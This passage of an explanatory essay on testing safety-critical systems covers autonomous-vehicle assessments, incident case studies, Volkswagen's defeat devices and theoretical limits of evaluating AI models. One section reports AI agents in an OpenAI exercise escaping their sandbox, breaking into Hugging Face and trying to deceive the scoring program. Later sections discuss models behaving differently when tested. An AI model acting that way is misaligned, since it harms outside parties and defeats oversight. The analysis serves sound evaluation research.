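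### A driving test for open-source software

Liu and colleagues built a competency test around chosen scenarios and a separate test to estimate the crash rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies both to Autoware.Universe, which is open-source self-driving software. The researchers gave the software the true positions of everything around it, so they tested its decisions but not its perception.

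The competency test resembles a driving examination, and an earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), used the name Driver Licensing Test. It covers 14 skills, with 33 to 99 concrete cases for each. The cut-in cases draw on 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic. The software drives each case three times and fails the skill if any run has a collision.

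Autoware.Universe passed six of the 14 skills tested and failed the other eight. It passed responding to a cut-in, following another car, responding to a vehicle drifting in from the next lane, stopping for people at a crosswalk, passing a stopped vehicle and obeying a traffic light.

| Skill failed | Cases | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Person crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
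| Oncoming vehicle drifting into the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Other vehicle turning left | 99 | 56% |
| Other vehicle entering a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Making a right turn | 37 | 32% |
| Entering a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Other vehicle turning right | 72 | 3% |
| Making an unprotected left turn | 91 | 3% |

The software over-reacted to 81 per cent of the cut-ins, including some that it passed. Liu and colleagues warn that needlessly hard braking can cause a rear-end crash. Each cut-in case includes only the car being tested and the vehicle cutting in, so it cannot show whether the braking would cause such a crash.

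The confidence they attach to a pass also depends on the strong assumption that a car which passes one case will pass similar cases. For cut-ins, they set the probability of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. The crash-rate test found a failure of this kind at one roundabout, where Autoware.Universe froze when an entering vehicle was in a particular position relative to it, but not when other vehicles entered slightly differently.

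For the crash-rate test, the researchers built a simulated copy of the university's test site, with an urban road, six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. The simulated drivers make human mistakes, such as overlooking a neighbouring vehicle for a while. At critical moments, the program makes the most threatening driver more likely to do something dangerous and gives the result proportionally less weight. If a driver would normally run a red light once in 10,000 chances and the program raises that to once in ten, a resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

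After about 3,500 laps, the software's estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles. Human drivers in Michigan have 3.00 recorded crashes per million miles, so the software crashed about 1,000 times as often. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap a little because many minor bumps go unrecorded, but that can't explain a factor of 1,000. Including the missing perception errors would probably have made the result worse. Liu and colleagues note that Autoware.Universe may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's, so the figure can't be applied to them.

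A system that crashes every 330 miles is also an easy case for the method, because ordinary simulation would find plenty of crashes without any weighting. Importance sampling matters most for a car that crashes about as rarely as human drivers do, and this trial didn't include one.

The laps exposed faults that developers could act on. Autoware's developers fixed the freeze at the roundabout after receiving the report. The software also proceeded when it had right of way, even if other drivers clearly weren't going to stop. At another junction, it stopped on a green light for a vehicle facing a red one because its predictions ignored traffic lights, a limitation the manual already listed.

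Liu and colleagues also tested two cars at the real test site. A Tesla Model 3 passed all ten tests, five with a dummy vehicle turning left and five with a dummy child crossing the road. Ten passes are compatible with a failure rate of one in four, and the team presents them only as a demonstration that outsiders can test a commercial car this way. A Lincoln running Autoware.Universe drove among virtual vehicles and had several virtual crashes, consistent with the simulation results.

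### Checking the simulator

Engineers can compare a simulator with the world at several levels. They can measure one part, such as a motor's thrust, or fly or drive the same manoeuvre in both and compare the logs. They can also check whether events occur as often in simulation as on the road, as Liu and colleagues did for human drivers. Their simulated traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records. This match is limited evidence of realism, because they had adjusted the simulated drivers' error rates until the crashes resembled real ones. A stronger check would use data that was not used in the adjustment, perhaps from another city.

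A mismatch between the simulator and the real world can hide failures, as it did for the motorway system whose simulator overstated its braking on wet roads. Other mismatches produce simulated failures that would never happen in reality. These do less harm because a tester can try to repeat the failure on a track and discover the mistake, whereas a pass gives no one a reason to repeat the test.

Zhao and colleagues use invented numbers to illustrate a statistical check on a simulator. A car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road, or 3.4 per cent. The assessor wants 95 per cent confidence that the simulator's rate is within 2 percentage points of the road rate.

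| Attempt | Near misses in simulation | Rate | Confidence in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original simulator | 45 of 2,000 | 2.25% | 83% |
| The same, with more runs | 102 of 4,000 | 2.55% | 91% |
| Improved simulator | 58 of 2,000 | 2.9% | Just over 95% |

More runs reduce random error but not the simulator's bias, so the last step required a better simulator. In the example, 50,000 runs give a rate between 2.69 and 2.98 per cent, but that narrow range describes the simulator rather than the car. The 500 road scenarios alone are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1.8 to 5 per cent, and a tolerance of 2 percentage points is large relative to a rate of 3 per cent.

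The check is much weaker for rare failures. If the car has no crashes in 500 road scenarios and none in 2,000 simulated ones, the two rates agree, but they would also agree if the simulator couldn't reproduce the kind of crash that matters. Equal rates can also come from different failures. Zhao and colleagues therefore want evidence about the quality of the physical models as well. In the University of York post, Burton similarly argues that engineers must validate a simulation before using it to justify less real-world testing. He expects some tests with real vehicles always to remain, because simulation suits known hazards better than unknown ones.

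### What the catalogue leaves out

A scenario that nobody listed adds nothing to the sum of f × c, as if it could never cause a crash. The 14 skills in the Michigan test correspond to crash types that made up 63.3 per cent of reported crashes in the surrounding county in 2021, so more than a third were of other types. The test also covers only some of the ways in which each type can happen, and Liu and colleagues say that the list doesn't represent all of urban driving.

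Crash records also describe human mistakes. People rarely stop at a green light for fear that cross traffic will run the red, so a catalogue built from their crashes is unlikely to include that fault. The crash-rate test found it because the test lets situations develop over a whole lap. But the simulated traffic can do only what its designers allowed, so the car never meets a driver reversing out of a driveway unless they made that possible.

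The drone's maker has less data to draw on, since parcel drones don't have decades of accident records. It could build a catalogue of scenarios from its first 1,000 trial flights, but if they all took place in summer, the catalogue would not include icy propellers or early darkness. Burton suggests reconstructing unexpected events from the field in simulation and varying them. This turns one bad flight into hundreds of tests, but only after the bad flight has happened.

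### Scenarios or miles

Zhao and colleagues argue that scenario-based testing lacks a statistical foundation. Testers have no sound rule for when to stop, because they can't try every combination of values, and any division of a continuous range into steps is partly arbitrary. Even complete coverage of a catalogue doesn't show how much risk remains. For example, nobody could calculate a car's crash rate from the fact that it passed all 14 Michigan skills.

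They also question whether testing chosen scenarios always improves safety more than ordinary driving does. Ordinary driving in effect samples scenarios at random, in proportion to how often they occur. Suppose a catalogue has 100 types of scenario, the tester can run 1,000 tests, and the car has one fault, which causes a failure in 1 per cent of the scenarios of a single type.

| Share of real driving made up by that type | Chance of finding the fault with 10 tests of each type | Chance with 1,000 random scenarios | Real failures before repair |
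|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0.1% | 1 per million scenarios |
| 1 in 5 | 10% | 86% | 2,000 per million scenarios |

Chosen scenarios are far better at finding the fault in the rare type, and random ones at finding the fault in the common type. Repairing the common fault prevents 2,000 times as many failures, though the rare fault might still matter more if it kills people. A tester who counts only the faults found would miss this difference. Zhao and colleagues use a simple model, in which every repair works and introduces no new fault, to prove that neither approach is always better.

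They call their models a proof of concept, and some of the data the models need are hard to get. The frequencies change as cities build new roads and dig up old ones. Before release, the drone's maker can only estimate how often children run into gardens during a delivery. Once flights begin, it can correct both that figure and the crash estimate based on it.

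## Why do systems that pass still surprise their makers?

In the five incidents below, the decisive fault lay more in what the tests left out than in how the makers ran them. The omissions are of five kinds, and tests of the parcel drone could have any of them.

| Gap | How it could affect the parcel drone |
|---|---|
| Missing requirement | The specification doesn't mention washing lines, so nobody tests for them |
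| Wrong assumption about people | The maker expects customers to stand back during the landing, but some reach up for the parcel |
| Unfamiliar condition | A white marquee covers the whole garden |
| Interaction between components | The battery rule sends the drone home while collision avoidance holds it behind a crane |
| Change made after testing | A new camera program reads water as flat ground, and the old landing code trusts it |

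Most serious incidents involve more than one of these gaps.

### The 737 MAX and the four-second pilot

Certification rules require airliners to be designed so that the pilot must pull harder and harder to bring the aircraft close to a stall. The Boeing 737 MAX didn't quite behave this way, because its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed too steep an angle between the wing and the airflow.

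Boeing also had to assess what would happen if MCAS did this by mistake. Its engineers graded the failure as "major" in normal flight, two grades below catastrophic. To check the grade, they moved the tail in a simulator as MCAS would, and the pilots coped. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that these trials had left out the sensor failure that would cause such a movement. A false angle reading also makes the control column shake and sets off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the crews of the real aircraft had to handle several problems at once instead of the single one tested in the simulator.

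The analysis followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within about four seconds. A US House committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Airline pilots were less prepared than he was, since their manuals didn't explain MCAS.

In October 2018, a miscalibrated sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Five months later, false readings started the same sequence on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and another 157 people died.

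MCAS met its requirement on both flights. A tester who fed it a high reading and looked for a nose-down movement would have recorded a pass. The main gap was the assumption about pilots, but an interaction made it worse, because the sensor that triggered MCAS also set off the warnings that distracted the crew.

### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car was still in development and had not passed any final test. Uber relied on a person behind the wheel to catch whatever the software missed.

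According to the NTSB's investigation, the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 70 kilometres an hour and was about 110 metres away from her. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it could have stopped in 27 metres. But Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't calculate that she was moving into the car's path.

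The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before it happened. Uber's engineers were worried about needless emergency braking, so they had programmed a one-second delay in which the system could check the danger or the operator could take over. They had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving. Full braking at 1.2 seconds would have come too late to avoid Herzberg, but on the figures above it would have cut the speed at impact from 63 to about 25 kilometres an hour.

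The operator was looking at her phone. The NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause, and criticised Uber for poor oversight of its operators and for doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine when they rarely have to intervene. Uber had also reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

The software lacked a requirement, and the safeguard against such gaps relied on a wrong assumption about people. Tests with pedestrians on crosswalks would not have revealed either problem, however often they were repeated. The right test was easy to run once engineers knew what to test. Uber later simulated the same encounter with revised software, and the car detected the pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time.

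### Pulling over after a collision

A driverless car that stops in a traffic lane after a minor bump is a hazard to others. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, therefore designed its cars to pull over after some collisions and stop where they were after others.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, which it was programmed to respond to by pulling over. The car moved about six metres with the woman still underneath, at up to 12 kilometres an hour. Exponent, an engineering firm hired to examine the crash, found that a camera had captured her legs but the software had not identified them as part of a person.

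Engineers could have anticipated each event separately, but the combination was unfamiliar, and in that combination a response meant to make the car safe caused further injury. Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars. It estimated that, without the repair, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 30 million miles without such a collision to support the claim that it happens less than once in 10 million miles. Engineers could run a test with a dummy under a stationary car in an afternoon, but they would first have to think of that scenario.

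Waymo has much more experience, but it still finds conditions that its cars handle badly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. In November 2026, the company issued two more recalls. One concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the other followed a collision in which a car had been obeying a police officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer.

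### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the lights are off and the arm is back in. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released new software that sometimes made its cars stop or slow down for the bus, then drive on too early.

Waymo explained the fault to NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software could classify a Waymo car waiting beside a school bus as blocking the bus and needing to move. The old feature was harmless with the old predictions, and the new predictions may well have been better on average, so engineers who tested the two parts separately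 might have found nothing wrong with either.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo car in Atlanta that stopped, then drove around the front of a school bus and past its extended arms, near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo linked 12 police citations and no collisions to the fault over about seven weeks. NHTSA estimated that the fleet drove about two million miles a week, which works out to roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles. The fleet's first 100 million miles were all driven before the software release involved.

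Waymo validated a repair and installed it on every car by 17 November. In early December, Austin's school district lent the company seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two cars. A district official says in School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* that the cars had "another two or three violations" after the test.

At least one later violation had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles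 with human drivers also passed the bus.

The repaired software may have worked as its engineers intended that morning. The error came from a person they had included as a safeguard, much as Uber had included its operator. Tests of the car alone can't measure how often remote staff misread a video image, so a maker has to test the car and remote staff together, with ordinary staff working at their usual speed.

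In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had fixed the problem, since most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the repair. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because few school buses run during the summer holidays and citations don't capture every violation. Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring, and the police never issued a citation for it.

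### Agents that left the exercise

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, to decide what safeguards they would need. In the exercise, called ExploitGym, an agent must use a software flaw to obtain a hidden string of text. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computer without internet access, and had tested the sandbox beforehand.

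The agents escaped through a connected service that supplied software packages. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and from Redwood Research examined the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board they had set up, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the exercise would be scored, so that they could deceive the scoring program.

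OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of all tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the board. The agents also wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the hidden text, which they already knew how to do. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

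Every item in the exercise tested whether an agent could exploit a particular flaw. None tested what it would do if the task had no solution, or whether it would attack a company that had no part in the exercise, so the scores alone would not have revealed either behaviour. OpenAI wrote a test for such behaviour only afterwards. In that test, agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the released ChatGPT product's instructions and controls. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often customers' agents would do the same, but it shows that a test of single agents can miss what a thousand connected agents will do.

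Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs of the problem. By OpenAI's account, in late May one team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know the board existed. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

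### Known and unknown hazards

In most of these incidents, the software ran as its engineers had written it. Older safety standards for cars deal mainly with parts that break, but ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

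| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Light rain, in which the drone has flown safely | Low sun, which blinds its camera |
| Unknown | A kite festival, which it would avoid without trouble | A glass roof, which it would mistake for open air |

The examples in the bottom row stop being unknown once somebody writes them down. Engineers try to shrink both hazardous groups. They deal with a known hazard, such as low sun, by adding a second sensor or by removing such conditions from the operational design domain. To find an unknown hazard, such as the glass roof, they have to explore through trial flights, random simulation or searches for failures. Once they find the roof, it moves to the top row and they can work on it.

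Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, point out that the standard requires an argument that few unknown hazards remain, but includes no method for setting a numerical limit for "few". They expect some always to remain in complex systems. Bright light in a camera is obvious to test, but a rare combination of surroundings and internal states may be impossible to predict. They also consider the standard too narrow, because it concentrates on the vehicle's technical limits. They propose that engineers also study "systemic failures", which arise from interactions among components, people, companies and regulators, as in the case of Waymo's remote assistant.

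The incidents show another difficulty with the table, which is that whether something counts as "known" depends on who knows it. A Boeing test pilot had experienced the danger of MCAS, and a team at OpenAI had seen the message board, but what they knew did not lead to a change in time.

The other is that a scenario can change columns without anyone noticing. Stopping for a school bus was a known scenario long before August 2025, but the new release made it hazardous. An engineer who updates the drone's software therefore can't assume that the scenarios in the top left still belong there.

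### Estimating what nobody has seen

Testers can't list the unknown scenarios, but they can estimate how likely the next trip is to include one. The method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Good published it in 1953 as a way to estimate what proportion of animals belong to species that a naturalist hasn't yet seen.

Suppose the drone's maker logs 10,000 trips and sorts every unforeseen event into kinds. Some kinds, such as a dog on the landing spot, have occurred many times. Twelve kinds have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next trip brings a new kind is

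number of kinds seen exactly once / number of trips = 12 / 10,000 = 0.12 per cent.

We can see why by removing one trip from the log and treating it as the next trip. It would contain a new kind of event only if none of the other 9,999 trips contained that kind, which means the full log contains it only once. If no trip had more than one such event, exactly 12 of the 10,000 trips meet this condition.

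The algebra gives the same answer. Let pᵢ be the probability that a trip brings an event of kind i. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once in n trips is the sum, over all kinds, of n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Dividing by n leaves

Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1).

Each term is the probability that kind i doesn't appear in n − 1 trips and then appears on the next one. The formula gives the expected number of new kinds on a trip that follows n − 1 others. For rare events, this is almost the same as the chance of meeting a new kind. With 10,000 trips, the difference between n − 1 and n is negligible. The tester doesn't need to know how many kinds exist or how likely any of them is.

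If ten drones make 20 deliveries a day each, a chance of 0.12 per cent per trip means a new kind of event about every four days at first. The count of 12 is partly luck, and true values from about 0.06 to 0.21 per cent would fit it reasonably well. The estimate also depends on several decisions by the maker:

- How finely to sort the events. If three of the 12 kinds are collisions with a gull, a crow and a pigeon, a tester who files them all under "bird" has one kind seen three times. Only nine single events remain, and the estimate falls to 0.09 per cent.
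- What to log. An event that nobody notices can't enter the count.
- When to start again. After an update like Waymo's, or a move to a new city, the old log may greatly understate the chance of something new.

### How bad the next surprise could be

The Good–Turing formula uses only the number of times each kind of event occurred, not how harmful it was, so 12 harmless surprises and 12 fatal ones give the same 0.12 per cent. The same count of surprises is consistent with the drone causing about 1.2 fatal surprises per million trips, if one new kind in 1,000 is fatal, or 120, if one in ten is.

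That all 12 kinds were harmless gives the maker only weak evidence that the next one will be too. Unseen kinds may differ from the seen ones, because the conditions that cause the worst accidents may be rarer than those that cause a delay. Even if unseen kinds do resemble the seen ones, 12 is a small sample. By the calculation used earlier for the drone's refusals, 12 harmless kinds in a row are compatible with up to 22 per cent of new kinds being fatal. At that rate, a fatal surprise would occur about once in 3,800 trips.

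The harm from real incidents varies just as widely. Such a count would treat Waymo cars moving off too soon after stopping for school buses as one new kind of event, and the Cruise car's attempt to pull over as another. Waymo reported no collisions from its fault, but Cruise's fault gravely injured a woman the first time anyone saw it.

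## Can a system behave well only because it is being tested?

The failures described so far came mostly from situations that the tests left out. A system can also pass because the test itself changes how it behaves. In the best-documented case, Volkswagen engineers wrote software that made cars behave differently during tests. The problem is harder with AI models, because a model can behave differently in tests than in real use without anyone programming it to.

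### Volkswagen in the laboratory and on the road

Starting with the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the full pollution controls on only during them. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number at about 590,000 vehicles. In normal driving, those with two-litre engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to health, and those with three-litre engines emitted up to nine times the limit.

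The difference came to light because engineers at West Virginia University, hired by a research organisation called the International Council on Clean Transportation, tested three diesel cars on the road. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how they put portable gas analysers in the cars and drove five routes in California, over motorways, city streets and hills. They also drove one of them, car B, nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. The emissions limit was about 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometre.

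| Car | NOx in the official laboratory test | NOx on the five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km, under half the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested in the laboratory | Within the limit, except in the hills (about 10 times) |

The engineers could exclude several innocent explanations. None of the cars reported a fault, and none had been driven far enough to wear out its catalyst. The road tests also began with warm engines, which normally emit less than cold ones. But the measurements did not show what caused the gap. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to these three cars, and suggested that the periodic cleaning of car A's soot filter made its emissions worse.

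WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two worst cars as Volkswagens. According to the California Air Resources Board (CARB) in *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, CARB and the EPA investigated further and demanded an explanation. In September 2015, 16 months after the university's report, Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained "defeat devices", the legal term for anything that bypasses or disables a required emission control.

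More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed the software, because the cars were clean in the laboratory. Comparing laboratory and road emissions worked because engineers could measure the same gas in both places and the difference was very large. Once investigators suspected the software, they could also look for the part of it that caused the difference, which is much harder to do in a neural network.

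### How European tests changed

European regulators had noticed a similar gap before the scandal. *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that the centre's measurements had pointed to the gap since 2012 and that work on a road test had begun in 2007. Since September 2017, new car models have had to pass both a road test with portable equipment and a more realistic laboratory test.

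The limit on the road was looser at first. Regulators multiplied the laboratory limit, 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre for diesel cars, by a "conformity factor":

- 2.1 from 2017, which allowed 168 milligrams;
- 1.43 from 2020, which allowed 114;
- 1.1 from 2023, which allowed 88.

The Joint Research Centre says the factor allows for measurement uncertainty on the road. But *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) says the first figure was meant to let manufacturers adapt gradually. Under that figure, a car approved in 2018 could emit twice the laboratory limit on the road and still comply.

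The new test seems to have worked. When the Joint Research Centre drove 117 cars on the road, most diesels approved under the old rules emitted far more than their limits, in some cases several grams per kilometre. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new rules met the road limit. The centre tested old and new models in the same way, so the improvement is unlikely to come from the measurements. But the improvement applies only within the temperatures, altitudes and driving styles that the rules cover.

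Authorities have therefore added checks so that they rely less on a single test before sale. DieselNet's *EU*, a guide to the rules, says that cars must keep complying for five years or 100,000 kilometres, and that the checks on cars in use include road tests. European market surveillance now also includes checks for defeat devices, and the EPA announced its own screening for them a week after it accused Volkswagen.

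The next European standard, Euro 7, adds monitoring by the car itself. According to the European Parliament, it applies to new types of cars and vans from 29 November 2026, and EUR-Lex lists separate rules on the monitoring systems and on manipulation. Monitoring during everyday driving reduces the difference between test and use, which matters more than making any one test stricter.

### Rare in tests, common in use

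Test results can mislead without any intent to cheat. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data that contain very little snow and then used in a snowy region. Snow is the trigger, meaning the condition that sets off the bad behaviour, and the car meets it much more often in use than in the tests.

If a trigger appears in 1 of 10,000 test inputs, 10,000 random tests have a chance of (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or 37 per cent, of missing it. A tester needs about 30,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of including the trigger at least once, and about 46,000 for a 99 per cent chance. The 3/n limit comes from the same arithmetic, but it doesn't describe real use here because the tests don't match the operational profile.

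Srivastava calculates how wrong an estimate of the risk in use must then be. He compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except when the trigger is present. Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, δ its share in use, and L the extra harm when it is present, on a scale from 0 to 1. Whatever method the tester uses to estimate the risk from m random tests, its average error on at least one of the two models will be no less than

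(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m.

Suppose the trigger is present in one in 10,000 test flights of the parcel drone but in one in five real deliveries, and the unsafe drone always fails when it is present. The true failure rate in deliveries is then 0 for the safe drone and 20 per cent for the unsafe one. If the tests miss the trigger, both drones have the same test record, so the tester must give them the same estimate. A low estimate will be badly wrong for the unsafe drone, and a high one will be wrong for the safe drone.

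Let q be the probability of missing the trigger and r the tester's estimate after a clean run. The average error is r for the safe drone and q × (20% − r) for the unsafe one. If these two drones are the only possibilities, the best compromise makes the two average errors equal, because this minimises the larger one. This gives r = 20% × q / (1 + q).

| Random tests | Chance of missing the trigger | Srivastava's minimum error | Error of the best compromise |
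|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 4.5 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 37% | 1.8 percentage points | 5.4 percentage points |
| 30,000 | 5% | 0.25 percentage points | 0.95 percentage points |

The general bound is therefore somewhat conservative in this case. The calculation also makes the tester's task easier by assuming that the tester knows what the unsafe drone does and how common the trigger will be. A real tester has to allow for many possible triggers.

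### Can a clever tester do better?

Testers don't have to choose inputs at random. Srivastava also considers an adaptive tester, who may try any input and use each answer to choose the next. In his model, a random rule scatters the triggers over all possible inputs, so every new input has the same probability ε of being one, whatever the tester has learned. The chance of finding a trigger in m attempts is then at most mε, and the error in the estimated risk is at least

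(εL / 4) × (1 − mε).

With ε = 1/10,000, L = 1 and 1,000 attempts, this minimum is 0.002 percentage points. It is so small because triggers scattered in this way are, on average, as rare in use as in testing, so the unsafe model would fail on about one in 10,000 real inputs. After 10,000 attempts the minimum is zero, and the theorem gives no useful bound. The theorem shows that a skilled tester can't find a trigger without a pattern much faster than by guessing at random, but it does not show that an adaptive tester could miss a failure that happens in one delivery out of five.

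Srivastava needs cryptographic assumptions to reach the stronger conclusion that a model could be unsafe throughout its real use while no tester with realistic computing power and access only to its inputs and outputs could tell it from a safe one.

All these results describe the worst case, in which the model gives no hint of its fault when the trigger is absent. Srivastava says they do not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. A tester can think to try snow, and a drone that will lose control in heavy snow may already wobble in light snow. A search program that looks for shrinking safety margins could follow that hint. The theorems mean that a tester who claims to have excluded every trigger must explain why the system could not contain one of the kinds they describe, but they don't show how likely such a system is.

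### What tests can say about a model's aims

Some makers of AI models want to know more than how a model behaves in their tests. They also want to know whether it has the aims they tried to give it, since those should shape its behaviour in situations they never tried. Santos-Grueiro argues that a finite set of tests can't settle this. His theorem has three assumptions:

- the tester sees behaviour in only a finite set of situations;
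- the model's behaviour may depend on information that is correlated with being tested;
- at least two possible sets of aims lead to the same behaviour in the tests and different behaviour elsewhere.

If a model behaves the same way under test whichever aims it has, the probability of each test result is also the same. No scoring rule can then distinguish between those aims, and repeating the tests doesn't help.

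The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the last assumption. If two explanations fit all the evidence, the evidence can't decide between them. Philosophers of science have long pointed out that this is true of any finite set of observations. Dijkstra's multiplier could have been built to give wrong answers only on one date in the next century, and no test before then would have ruled that out. Engineers dismiss that possibility because they know how people build multipliers. They know much less about which aims a training process tends to produce, so the theorem matters more for AI models, but it can't be used to work out how likely those aims are.

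A second result is more useful for designing tests. Santos-Grueiro shows that the difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in use can't exceed a limit set by how much the model can learn about which situation it is in:

V ≤ √(2I).

V is the largest difference between tests and real use in the probability of any action or group of actions. I is the information, in natural units, that everything the model observes carries about which of the two it is in. The formula assumes that tests and real use are equally likely. Suppose the only clue correctly indicates "test" or "real" 60 per cent of the time. Then I is about 0.02 and V is at most 0.20, so if the drone obeys a stranger's order in 1 per cent of tests, it might do so in up to 21 per cent of cases in real use. If the clue is worthless, I is zero and the behaviour must be the same in both.

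But I covers every difference between tests and use, including ordinary ones such as more wind or longer flights, so the tester could reduce it to zero only by drawing the tests from real use. The limit is also only the largest possible difference in behaviour, and a model that always recognises a test may still behave the same way everywhere.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the danger with a simulated robot that must cross a grid without touching lava. Guardrails always marked the safe path in the test layouts but were present only half the time in deployment. He compared a robust robot with one designed to take a risky short cut when it detected few guardrails, and ran each for 100,000 episodes in both settings.

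| Robot | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Behaviour depends on guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

The second robot scored slightly better in the tests, but the difference is no larger than chance would produce. A tester who thought of removing half the guardrails would probably have caught the fault, since five such episodes have a 96 per cent chance of including a failure, but it is hard to guess which feature of the tests matters. Because the robot was designed to have this fault, the simulation shows that such a fault is possible, but not how common it is.

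### Recognising a test and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Researchers can measure it by asking the model, by counting remarks about tests in its written reasoning, or by looking for signs in its internal states. None of these measurements shows whether the model would have behaved differently if it had believed the situation was real.

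In May 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked leading models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, using 1,000 examples from 61 datasets. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. The experiment measured only whether models could recognise a test, not whether they behaved differently during one. Asking the question may prompt a model to look for clues it would otherwise ignore. A model that answers badly may still respond to a clue it can't describe.

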